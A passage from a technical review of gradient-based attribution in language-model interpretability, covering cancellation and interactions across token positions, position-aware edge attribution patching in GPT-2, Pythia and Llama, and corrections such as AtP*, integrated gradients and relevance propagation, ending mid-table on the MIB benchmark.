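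The hair latent resembles token 2 in the table. It is presumably inactive on "In my experience,", so its attribution there would be close to zero, although adding it has a strong effect. But Arad and colleagues were criticising selection by activity alone, and attribution does better because it also includes the slope. The OpenAI experiments suggest that this mismatch between attribution and effect is often tolerable when choosing latents, since many of the top 100 by attribution did change the answers when steered. Choosing tokens is harder, because a latent can have its attribution at one token and most of its influence at another, as in the table.

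Comparing a bad answer with a good one doesn't remove the problem. Both answers have the same *x* because they follow the same prompt. Suppose *s* at token 2 is 0.5 for the bad answer, as in the table, and −0.5 for the good one. Adding 1 there lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.5 and raises it on the good one by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by e, or about 2.7. The difference in attribution at token 2 is still zero, because the latent wasn't active there.

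### When tokens interact

The sum of the attributions is only a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the latent at every token. It can be wrong even if every per-token attribution is exactly right, because the latent's effect at one token may depend on whether it is present at another. For example, suppose the latent has values x₁ = x₂ = 1 at two tokens and ablation sets them to 0, and let *c* be a positive amount of loss.

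Suppose first that the latent is redundant, so that having it at either token is enough:

L = c(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

The loss starts at 0. Setting x₁ alone to 0 leaves it at 0, because the factor (1 − x₂) is still 0, and the same holds for setting x₂ alone to 0. The slopes are also 0, so both attributions and their average are 0. But ablating both tokens raises the loss to *c*. The average therefore fails here even at estimating the effect of ablating every token, the intervention it suits best.

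Now suppose that the model needs the latent at both tokens:

L = c(1 − x₁x₂)

This is a conjunction, like the earlier loss of 5 − 3pq. The attributions sum to 2*c*, but ablating both tokens raises the loss only to *c*. Ablating either token alone would have been enough.

Exact patching of one token at a time would give the same misleading numbers, 0 and 0 in the redundant case and *c* and *c* in the conjunction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching several parts of a model together equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. The interaction is +*c* in the redundant case and −*c* in the conjunction. Four tokens have 11 such groups, and 100 tokens have about 10³⁰, so measuring them all is impossible for prompts of ordinary length.

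Second derivatives capture the pairwise part of the interaction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* notes that patching several components together adds a cross term for each pair, which scores for single components omit. In both examples the cross term accounts for the whole error, and including it changes the estimates of 0 and 2*c* to *c*. Checking the curvature at each token separately would miss this error, because the loss is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, and vice versa. One extra backward pass along the joint change gives the total of the cross terms for one latent, but two million latents would need two million passes.

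Both patterns occur in attention. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe redundancy between token positions. In their example, a head puts attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. The weights must add up to one, so suppressing attention to token 1 moves its weight to token 2, and the output stays at 1. Only suppressing attention to both tokens moves the weight to token 3 and lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to each attention score is close to zero in such cases, even though the two tokens together determine the output.

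They found this redundancy in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on their thresholds and concern attention scores rather than SAE latents. But a latent that makes a token attract attention acts through those scores, so if it is present at two tokens with similar content, its attribution through this route will be too low at both.

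Conjunctions arise because an attention score is a product of two vectors, the query from the attending token and the key from the token it attends to. Edin and colleagues give an example with single numbers. An input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the score by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full effect through both the query and the key. If the two factors came from the same latent at two different tokens, each token would have an attribution of 180, and the sum would again be double the true effect.

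Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either word breaks the completion, so each has the full effect when tested alone. Adding the two effects therefore gives twice the effect of corrupting both words together.

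Interactions can be large in real models, although the best measurements are of heads rather than tokens. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contribute 1.44 to the correct answer when the circuit is intact, but they favour the wrong name once the circuit is patched, so patching them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. No score for these heads in isolation could show both effects, because the direction of their effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

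Edin and colleagues adjust the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. They flatten the attention weights before computing the gradient, so that tokens with other content get some weight and the slope doesn't vanish. But they point out that this is right only if the intervention would change all the interacting scores. The joint effect is therefore the one to estimate when ablating at every token. If only one token is ablated, the near-zero effect in the redundant case is correct, and a gradient that corrected for redundancy would overstate the ablation's effect.

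### What was computed before averaging

Unlike the interactions, the differences between A, B and C take no extra computation to find, because the method already calculates the per-token values and then discards them. Keeping this information also takes little memory, since every latent's attributions can be calculated from the activation vector and the gradient vector at each token. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers, so storing both vectors for a 100-token prompt takes 153,600 numbers. A researcher could rank latents by the average and then calculate the per-token attributions for only the top 100.

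Finding which tokens of the completion the latent affected takes more work. The log-loss is a sum over the completion's tokens, so the attribution at each prompt token is also a sum, with one term for each completion token. For a four-token prompt and a three-token completion, the full set of attributions is a grid of 12 numbers, and the usual method calculates only the four row totals. An attribution of 0.8 at prompt token 1 could come entirely from the first completion token, or it could be the sum of 1.5 from the first and −0.7 from the last. In the second case, the latent made the start of the completion more likely and the end less likely. Separating the terms takes one backward pass for each completion token, so a 300-token completion would need 300 passes instead of one.

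*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) calculated attributions for separate output tokens and found that they were similar for nearby tokens but changed substantially over longer stretches of the answer. This change does not seem to matter much for choosing a steering direction. On a set of examples for Qwen3-4B, steering vectors based on attributions to the first output token, the last, the first five or the whole answer all moved the output in the same direction.

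It matters more for finding the responsible tokens. The original prompt accounted for most of the attribution in the early and middle parts of the answer, but the share from words the model had already written grew steadily. An attribution that covers only the prompt, like Dupre la Tour and Mossing's, therefore explains less of the end of a long reply than of its beginning.

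## Circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia: scores summed over positions and scores kept apart

The four-token example shows how a sum over positions can mislead, but not how often this happens in real models. The best measurements of that come from research on circuits, because the usual method for finding a circuit also sums gradient estimates over all the tokens of a prompt. This research scores connections between attention heads and MLPs rather than SAE latents, but the arithmetic is the same.

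### Edge attribution patching

Circuit researchers treat a model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from node *u* to a later node *v* because *v* reads from the residual stream, which includes *u*'s output. To patch one edge, the experimenter gives *v* the output that *u* had on a corrupted prompt, while all other nodes still receive *u*'s clean output.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of such a patch as

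g(u → v) = (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z*ᵤ are *u*'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the task's metric, such as a logit difference, with respect to *v*'s input, so the score is again slope times distance. The method averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top *k* as the circuit. On three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand, edge attribution patching recovered the circuits better overall than an older algorithm that makes real patches.

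Like a latent, an edge has a separate score at every token position, and researchers usually sum these scores. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that the resulting circuit contains an edge either at every position or at none. People who trace circuits by hand, as in the sentence about John and Mary, avoid this problem because they can assign each head to particular positions.

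### How much the ranking changes

Haklay and colleagues describe two errors that the sum can cause. One is cancellation, which pushed latent C down the ranking in the four-token example. The other, which they call overestimation, occurs when an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with a large effect at one. Suppose edge P scores 100 at one position and 0 elsewhere, and edge Q scores 15 at each of ten positions. Q's sum of 150 puts it above P, although its score at each position is much smaller than P's score of 100.

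Q's higher rank is correct if a researcher ablates each edge at every position, because Q's total effect is larger. If the aim is a small circuit that lists each edge separately at each position, P is the better choice, because it contributes 100 with one entry and Q needs seven entries to contribute more.

To measure both errors, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in three ways. Within each example, they combined an edge's position scores by one of these rules, and then added up the results over the examples:

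| Rule for one example | Result for scores of 5, −4 and 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute sum: drop the signs, then add | 10 |
| Signed sum: add, then drop the sign | 2 |
| Maximum: take the largest score, ignoring signs | 5 |

The absolute sum and the signed sum differ only if an edge has scores of both signs, so comparing these two rankings measures cancellation. Comparing the absolute sum with the maximum measures overestimation, because many small effects add up in the sum but not in the maximum. As a control, Haklay and colleagues applied the same rule to three different subsets of the data and compared the rankings. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked edges in one ranking that are missing from the other.

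| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Changing the rule therefore replaces about one in six of the top 1% of edges, while changing the prompts replaces about one in 26. The order of the edges changes too. In the top 1%, the rank correlation is 0.76 for the cancellation comparison and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with 0.98 in both controls. The rankings differ most at the top of the list, the part that matters for a small circuit.

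However, more than four fifths of the top 1% of edges stay the same under either comparison. The percentages don't show how far the other edges moved. Some may have slipped from just inside the top 1% to just outside it, which would hardly matter, and others may have dropped to the bottom, like the edge in a full cancellation.

The comparisons also don't show which ranking is right, because the signed sum is still the right score for patching an edge at every position. All three rules start from the same gradient estimates, which can be poor. In the 2023 paper, the estimates correlated only weakly with the effects of real patches (R² = 0.27) on a task of completing Python documentation. Haklay and colleagues measured cancellation and overestimation on only one task and one model, so the 17% figure may not hold elsewhere.

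### Edges between positions

A circuit with positions needs edges between positions as well as separate scores for each position. An ordinary edge connects two nodes at the same position, since each position has its own residual stream. In the sentence about John and Mary, attention heads move the deciding information from position 10 to position 14. A graph with only ordinary edges would leave those two positions unconnected.

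Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching, adds the missing connections. A head at position *t* compares its query with the key at each position *t′* up to and including *t* to determine how much attention each position gets. It then reads a value vector from each position in proportion to that attention. The method therefore puts three edges between *t′* and *t* for every head, one each for the query, the key and the value.

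To score one of these edges, the method replaces that vector with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output at *t*, and multiplies the change by the gradient:

g ≈ (z*ₜ − zₜ) · ∇M

where zₜ is the head's clean output, z*ₜ is the recalculated one, and the gradient is taken with respect to that output.

For example, suppose a head at position 2 splits its attention equally between position 1, where the value is 4, and position 2, where the value is 0. Its output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Suppose also that the metric rises by 1 for each unit of output.

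- If the corrupted value at position 1 is 0, the output falls to 0 and the value edge scores −2.
- If the corrupted key at position 1 lowers that position's attention weight to 0.25, the other weight rises to 0.75. The output falls to 1 and the key edge scores −1.
- If the corrupted query raises the weight on position 1 to 0.75, the output rises to 3 and the query edge scores +1.

The value edge concerns what the head reads, while the key and query edges concern where it reads from. A single score for the link between the two positions would combine all three, and here the key and query scores would cancel. The method replaces the query only in its comparison with the key at *t′*, so a query edge also belongs to one pair of positions.

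This calculation computes the attention step exactly, including how lower attention at one position raises it at others, and uses the gradient only to estimate what happens after the head's output. But the method still changes one vector at a time, so it doesn't solve the redundancy problem that Edin and colleagues described, in which both key edges score close to zero if a head reads the same content from two tokens.

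Separating positions makes the graph much larger. On the indirect-object prompts, it has about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Taking the highest-scoring edges could produce disconnected pieces, so Haklay and colleagues start at the model's output at the last position and repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node that has no path back to the input tokens.

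### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Researchers can average scores position by position in this task because every prompt has 12 tokens and each position has the same role in all of them. Most datasets, like the prompts in OpenAI's search for misaligned latents, aren't so regular.

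Haklay and colleagues address this with a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into the same sequence of labelled spans. A span can contain one or more tokens, so "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the span "Subject". The human-written schema for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has nine spans. "Mary", both mentions of "John" and the final "to" each have their own span, while "to the store," and "gave a drink" are spans of several tokens.

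Haklay and colleagues score an edge between two spans by summing the scores of all the token-level edges between them, then averaging over the examples. They build the circuit from these span edges. To test it on a particular prompt, they convert each span edge back into all its token-level edges.

This still sums scores over positions, but only within each span. If an edge scores 0.5 at "gave" and −0.5 at "drink", its score for the span is zero. If the edge does enter the circuit, it enters at all three tokens of "gave a drink". Less is lost than before, because scores in different spans can't cancel, but how much is lost depends on where the schema's boundaries fall.

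The Greater-Than results suggest that span boundaries matter. Haklay and colleagues used human-written schemas and also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, write some from examples. Claude's schema put all four digits of the starting year into one span, which mixes two kinds of information, since the first two digits give the century and the last two set the limit that the answer has to exceed. The human schema separates the two pairs, and small circuits built with it were more faithful to the model being studied.

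Haklay and colleagues then gave Claude a mask marking the tokens to which the metric was most sensitive. They calculated the mask from the gradient at each token's input vector. With it, Claude also separated the two pairs of digits, and its schema no longer differed significantly in faithfulness from the human one. Deciding which tokens' scores to add together therefore first required a separate score for each token.

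Schemas also need the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. The repeated name comes first in half of the indirect-object templates and second in the other half. One schema could cover both orders only by putting the two names into one span, which would mix the signals that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Haklay and colleagues treated the two orders as separate datasets.

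### Faithfulness on three tasks

To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues ablate every edge outside it and compare the result with the full model. Their preferred measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model produce the same next token. A softer measure divides the circuit's score on the task metric by the full model's. They use 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it.

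The experiments covered GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and the indirect-object task, and Llama-3-8B on the indirect-object task and Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias. In all four cases, circuits that kept positions separate reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. On Greater-Than, they were about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Part of this saving presumably comes from how edges are counted. A circuit without positions has to keep each edge at all 12 positions of a Greater-Than prompt, so it counts as 12 edges in the larger graph. For ordinary edges, this could explain a factor of about 12, which is less than the reported saving. The rest would have to come from better choices of edges or from the added attention edges. The experiment changes all of these together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding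 cancellation.

Ablating most edges at most positions usually leaves the model's answer unchanged, which shows that effects in these tasks are concentrated. This evidence comes from actual interventions, unlike the comparison of rankings, and it supports intervening at selected positions when the task has a regular structure.

The results on Winobias were less clear. In one example, the model reads that a doctor offered a nurse some apples "because she had too many", and must then complete a statement about whom "she" refers to. The right answer is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of prompts of this type. Haklay and colleagues kept only those prompts, so a faithful circuit should reproduce the mistake. Yet small circuits often gave the right answer, and the bias returned only as the circuits grew.

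This reversal was especially strong in circuits with separate positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers, but they didn't analyse individual components. A small circuit is therefore not a reliable summary of the whole model, because the edges with the highest scores can favour one answer even when the full model gives the other.

### A copying task with less cancellation

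*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found much less cancellation in a different setting. It mainly studies whether Pythia models, an open family of language models, use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. Each edge in the paper's circuits is either present at all positions or absent at all of them, so an appendix examines what this might have hidden.

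The check calculates a score for every edge at every position in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It uses a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Adding the signed scores over positions preserved 87–93% of the total absolute attribution, so 7–13% cancelled out. The last position, where the model predicts the target, accounted for 64–74% of the total.

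In the copying task, an edge's scores at different positions mostly agree in sign. Summing scores of opposite sign cancels equal amounts of positive and negative attribution, so a loss of 7–13% means that only 3.5–6.5% of the attribution had the opposite sign to the rest of its edge. Concentration at the last position doesn't guarantee this agreement. If an edge had 70% of its attribution there and the other 30% had the opposite sign, 60% would cancel.

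The 7–13% can't be compared directly with the 17.1% for GPT-2 small, because the first is a share of the attribution and the second is a share of the top edges that change. Suppose 100 edges each have a total absolute attribution of 1. If every edge loses 10% to cancellation, the ranking doesn't change. If ten edges lose everything and the other 90 lose nothing, the overall loss is still 10%, but those ten fall to the bottom of the ranking.

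The two papers also seem to handle variation between examples differently. Haklay and colleagues drop the scores' signs within each example. The Pythia check apparently starts from scores that already combine the examples, so an edge whose sign varies from prompt to prompt would have lost attribution before the measurement began.

Even so, the two tasks probably do differ, partly because of the choice of corrupted prompt. As in Nanda's patching example, the activations in the two runs are identical before the first token that differs, so the attribution at those positions is zero. The corrupted prompts for the copying task replace only the second occurrence of the five words, so an edge can have nonzero attribution at only five positions.

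| Task | What replaces the clean activations | Positions that can have attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | A prompt with a random ending in place of the repeated words | The last 5 |
| Greater-Than | A prompt whose starting year ends in 01 | The last 5 of 12 |
| Indirect object | A prompt with three other names | All from the first name onwards |
| Winobias | An average over 16 prompts | Nearly all |

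A position can matter and still get an attribution of zero. In the copying task, the target word appears in the first half of the prompt, and the model has to read it from there. But the target is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so its position gets no attribution. Position-aware edge attribution patching wouldn't help, since the keys and values at that position are also the same in both runs. The comparison is designed to show how the model uses the repetition, and it excludes the position where the answer is stored.

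The indirect-object prompts allow more cancellation because attribution can be nonzero at almost every token. The metric may also contribute, since it is the difference between the logits of two names in the prompt. An edge carrying information about names could raise the metric at "Mary" and lower it at "John". In the copying prompts, only one word is the right continuation, and most of the attribution is at the position that predicts it. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the models and gradient methods also differed. Applying the same measure to both tasks in one model would help separate the causes.

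Winobias is the closest case in the table to OpenAI's latents, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compare each activation with an average. This comparison excludes almost no positions in advance. Neither circuit paper measured cancellation under those conditions, so the low figure for Pythia is only weak evidence that little cancels in OpenAI's averages.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that summing over positions hid only a small difference between circuits for rarer and more common words. For the edges these circuits shared, the proportion of attribution at different positions was one to two percentage points above the variation between repeated runs. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models. But the check used only attribution. A circuit that keeps an edge at every position will work on both kinds of words even if they need it at different positions, so the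 paper may somewhat overstate how well circuits transfer between the two kinds.

### A method based on the gradients of the weights

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer method that doesn't use corrupted prompts. They calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. For each task, they take 100 examples, write five paraphrases of each, and average the gradients over the paraphrases. They then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to the 100 averages, separately for the attention heads and the MLP of each layer.

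In the decomposition, opposite gradients from different examples don't cancel as they do in a plain mean. If the gradient along some direction is 3 in one example and −3 in another, the mean is 0, but the decomposition still finds the direction because it works with squared sizes. A head scores highly if its weights account for a large share of the main directions in its layer. Zhang and colleagues multiply this share by a measure of how consistently the gradients of the whole layer's attention or MLP point the same way. Cancellation between examples can therefore still lower the scores of all the heads in a layer, but it doesn't change their order.

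On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method ranked heads about as well as, or better than, edge attribution patching and its variants. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that people had found by hand. Rankings based only on the size of the gradients, or only on how consistently they point the same way, did worse.

But the method doesn't keep positions apart. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a weight matrix is already a sum over the prompt. If the matrix turns an input xₜ into an output at each position, and gₜ is the gradient with respect to that output, then

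∇W = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ

The sum over positions comes before the decomposition, which works only on differences between examples. This sum is less prone to cancellation than a sum of attributions, because each term also contains the input xₜ. For example, if a matrix has two inputs and one output, g is 1 at one position and −1 at another, and the input vectors there are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the terms add up to (1, −1). With these values of g, the terms cancel completely only if the two input vectors are the same.

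Dropping positions makes it easy to combine paraphrases of different lengths without a schema. The result is a ranking of heads and MLP weight matrices for the whole prompt. To find the tokens where one of those heads matters, a researcher would have to go back to the activations and gradients at each position.

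## Per-token estimates checked against real interventions

Keeping a separate attribution for every token prevents cancellation between tokens, but each attribution is still a gradient estimate and can be close to zero at a token where the real effect is large. Comparing the estimates with the measured effects of real patches tests them directly.

### Good for heads, poor for the residual stream

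Nanda made an early comparison of estimates with real patches on GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. The estimates were accurate for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. They were poor for the residual stream and the first layer's MLP. Scoring the heads separately at each position gave similar results to scoring them over the whole prompt. This didn't surprise Nanda, since each head acts mainly between one pair of positions.

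The size of the change explains much of the difference. Patching a head changes only the small amount it adds to the residual stream, whereas patching the stream replaces the whole vector. Later parts of the model read the stream after a normalisation step that divides the vector by its size, and a linear approximation of this step is accurate only for small changes.

Suppose the vector is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by the length makes the first entry 0.6. Adding 0.1 to the first entry before dividing raises the result to 0.6126, and the gradient predicts 0.6128. Replacing the whole vector with (5, 0) raises the result to 1, an increase of 0.4, but the gradient predicts an increase of 0.64.

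Ablating an SAE latent changes the residual stream along only one direction, so it should usually resemble patching a head more than patching the whole stream. The estimate will be worse at tokens where that direction makes up a large part of the residual stream vector.

### Why an important token can score near zero

Kramár and colleagues tested the estimates more systematically, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored every neuron, and each head's query, key, value and output, separately at every token position. In one pair of prompts, the first asked for Barcelona's country and the second for Beijing's. Another pair was a version of the indirect-object task, and a third consisted of two unrelated passages.

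They looked mainly for components with a large real effect but a low estimate, which may never be patched because they rank so far down the list. The opposite error is easier to fix, because patching the top-ranked components soon shows which ones don't matter.

Many of the components the estimates missed were queries and keys, which they missed because attention was saturated. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−s), where *s* is the token's score relative to the other tokens. The curve is almost flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

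Suppose *s* is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 after the patch, so the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, about a thirtieth of the real one. The gradient makes this token's key look unimportant because the head is reading the token almost exclusively.

The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. This takes little compute because changing one key scales all the other tokens' weights by the same factor. If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and patching the first key lowers its weight to 0.2, the other two must sum to 0.8 instead of 0.4, so they double to 0.6 and 0.2. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The method still changes one key at a time, so it doesn't correct for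 redundancy between tokens.

Cancellation within a single position causes a different error. A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the final prediction is read from, and indirectly, through its effect on later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so a real patch changes the loss by 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too small.

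A per-token attribution sums over all the paths from that token to the output, so contributions from different paths can cancel even when the tokens are kept apart. This cancellation is separate from the one caused by averaging over tokens.

To counter it, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the component above is in the first layer of a five-layer model, and its indirect effect runs entirely through layer 3:

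| Blocked layer | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (the component's own) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 |

The new score is 10.3/4, or about 2.6. This overestimates the real effect, which is 1, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to patch it.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for saturation. In one test on Pythia-12B, the procedure recovered three neurons that the plain estimate had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which suggests heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. An MLP neuron can have a direct effect only at the last position, because that is where the model predicts the next token.

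The combined method, AtP*, needs an extra backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results almost halves this computation. On single prompts it found important components that the plain estimate missed, but these were a small minority. Blocking layers helped less when estimates were averaged over many prompts, because this cancellation depends closely on the prompt. Averaging over prompts can therefore make up for a bad estimate on one prompt with better ones on others, which averaging over tokens can't do.

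Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a token's score shows how much a component matters there but not whether it makes the output more or less likely. Someone choosing where to suppress a feature needs the sign and has to get it from the plain estimate or a real patch.

### Checking the top of the list and the rest

Kramár and colleagues patch the top-ranked components one at a time, which leaves the rest untested. To bound the effects the ranking could have missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects are additive, the difference estimates that component's own effect. For example, if subsets with a neuron at token 7 change the loss by 5 on average, and subsets without it change the loss by 3, the neuron's estimated effect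 is 2.

A statistical test then turns these differences into a bound, such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining component has an effect above 0.3". More random subsets give a tighter bound. In one example, the procedure found the largest missed component reasonably early. In another, no large component had been missed, and the bound kept falling as the sample grew.

The bound applies to components one at a time, so a redundant pair can pass the test. Suppose ablating a latent at just one of two tokens doesn't change the loss, but ablating it at both raises the loss by 5. If each component has a 1% chance of being in a subset, only 1% of the subsets that include the latent at one token also include it at the other. The measured effect is then 0.05 for each token, so a bound of 0.3 would be correct for both.

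Kramár and colleagues measured how well the estimates rank components, not how closely they match the size of the real effects. They left SAE latents for later work. They expect gradient estimates to work better on small components than on whole layers, and recommend ordinary patching for whole layers. Ranking latents at each token and then patching the top ones would be consistent with their advice, but their results don't show how many latents would need to be patched.

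### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients, the 2017 method that the Pythia copying study also used, averages the slope between the starting value and the final value. In the earlier example with a loss of 8 − 2x + 0.1x², the plain gradient estimated an effect of 2.8, but the real effect was 3.2. The slope is −1.4 at the starting value of 3 and −1.8 at the final value, the average of 1. The mean of these two slopes is −1.6, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives exactly 3.2.

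Averaging the gradients also handles saturation. For the attention weight that fell from 0.998 to 0.5, the slopes at five evenly spaced points between 6 and 0 average 0.083. Multiplying by 6 gives a fall of 0.498, which is correct to three decimal places.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of averaged gradient attribution in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The first blends the input vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several steps and runs the model on each blend, so five steps need only about five times as many passes as one. The second blends the activations themselves, which must be done separately for each layer, so the number of passes is also multiplied by the number of layers.

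Neither version moves one token at a time, and this affects what a per-token score means. The earlier latent that is redundant at two tokens has a loss of c(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). When both values go from 1 to 0 together, the average slope for each is −c/2. Each token then scores c/2, and the scores sum to c, the true effect of ablating both. The plain gradient gave 0 for each.

Integrated gradients along a joint path therefore corrects the total, which is the right quantity for an intervention at every token. But ablating the latent at either token alone does nothing, so c/2 is wrong for an intervention at only one of them. In the opposite case, where the model needs the latent at both tokens, each token again scores c/2, although ablating either one alone has the full effect *c*. The scores are the same whether an intervention must cover both tokens or only one.

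### Relevance propagation

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses as much compute as plain attribution but changes the rules of the backward pass. The new rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The ordinary gradient accounts for every nonlinearity in the model, but these rules treat some quantities as constants.

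One rule holds the divisor in the normalisation step fixed. In the example of replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0), the divisor stays at 5, so the predicted rise is 2/5 = 0.4, which is exactly right because both vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues had expected this kind of rule to help, since clean and patched activations often have similar lengths even when they point in different directions.

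Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 multiplies its input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. Another rule holds this factor fixed when estimating the effect of a patch. At *x* = −0.75, the factor is 0.227 and the output is −0.17, which is almost the lowest point of the curve, so the slope is nearly zero. Patching *x* to 0 raises the output by 0.17, but the gradient gives an estimate of almost no change. Holding the factor fixed gives 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.17, which matches the real change. For a patch to 1, the real change is 1.01. The rule gives 0.40, which is too low but much closer than the gradient's estimate of 0.001.

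Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with the effects of real patches on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. They summed the scores over the entries of each vector, which apparently left one score for each layer and position. The table gives the correlations between the estimates and the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. The first number in each cell is for plain gradients and the second is for relevance propagation.

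| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The results for GPT-2 small fit Nanda's finding that plain gradients do very well for attention and badly for MLPs. Relevance propagation removes most of the error in the smaller models but leaves a lot in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. A correlation of 0.55 means that the estimates account for about 30% of the variation in the real effects. One model is not enough to show that size is the cause, but results from GPT-2 may not carry over to much larger models.

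These experiments also used no special rule for attention. The saturation that Kramár and colleagues fixed is therefore a separate problem, and combining the two fixes might help.

The same paper also tests SAE latents at individual token positions. Pythia-70M had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The prompts followed fixed templates, as in the Greater-Than task, so the researchers could average the scores separately at each position. They used 300 examples to select latents at particular positions, mean-ablated the others, and measured performance on 100 new examples. Roughly 100 latents preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half took about 1,500 neurons.

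On this test, relevance propagation did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the compute. This is good evidence that per-token scores can select a useful set of latents, but weaker evidence about each individual score, because the ablation tests the whole set at once. The test also used a tiny model that had to predict only a single word. The researchers leave free-form text and cases with no obvious corrupted prompt to future work, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing's misaligned answers fall into both categories.

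### What the benchmark results measure

Mueller and colleagues built MIB so that researchers could compare such methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked ones, testing sizes from 0.1% of all connections upwards, and replaces the values of the rest with those from another prompt.

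One of its two measures is the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over all these sizes. The best score is 0. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
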